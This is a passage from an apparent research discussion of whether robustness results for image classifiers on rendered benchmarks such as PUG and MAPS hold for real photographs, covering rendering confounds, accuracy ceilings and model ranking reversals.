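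Differences between renders of the same asset are more reliable, especially when photographs show a similar effect. ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual positions and places also caused large drops in accuracy. Kirupakaran found that classifiers did worse on smaller photographs, and Bersch and colleagues found that the background mattered. These studies make it unlikely that the effects in PUG and MAPS exist only in renders, though they don't confirm the exact sizes of those effects.

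In the training experiment on PUG: Animals, the network learned from renders in the same style as the test images, so an unfamiliar rendering style can't explain why it did worse on new backgrounds.

A real effect can look too small if rendering has already lowered accuracy. A model that recognises 40% of the objects in the default scene can lose at most 40 points when they are tilted, so it may look less sensitive than a model that starts at 70% only because its starting accuracy is lower.

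Rankings of models are harder to interpret when the models were trained on different images. CLIP ViT-L/14 outperforms ResNet-50 on most factors in PUG: ImageNet, which may be because it is less sensitive to the changes or because it was trained on more rendered images. Its training pictures were collected from the web and probably include game screenshots and computer-generated product images. The MAPS comparison avoids this problem because its models were all trained on the same photographs.

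Rendering could also explain why Swin beats ViT-Base on every factor in PUG: ImageNet, since Swin may cope better with rendered images in general. A change in the order of two models is harder to explain this way. Swin scored 7.4 points higher than ViT-Large when the background changed, but 2.8 points lower when the texture changed. A fixed disadvantage on renders can't produce both results, so this reversal is better evidence that the two models are sensitive to different things.
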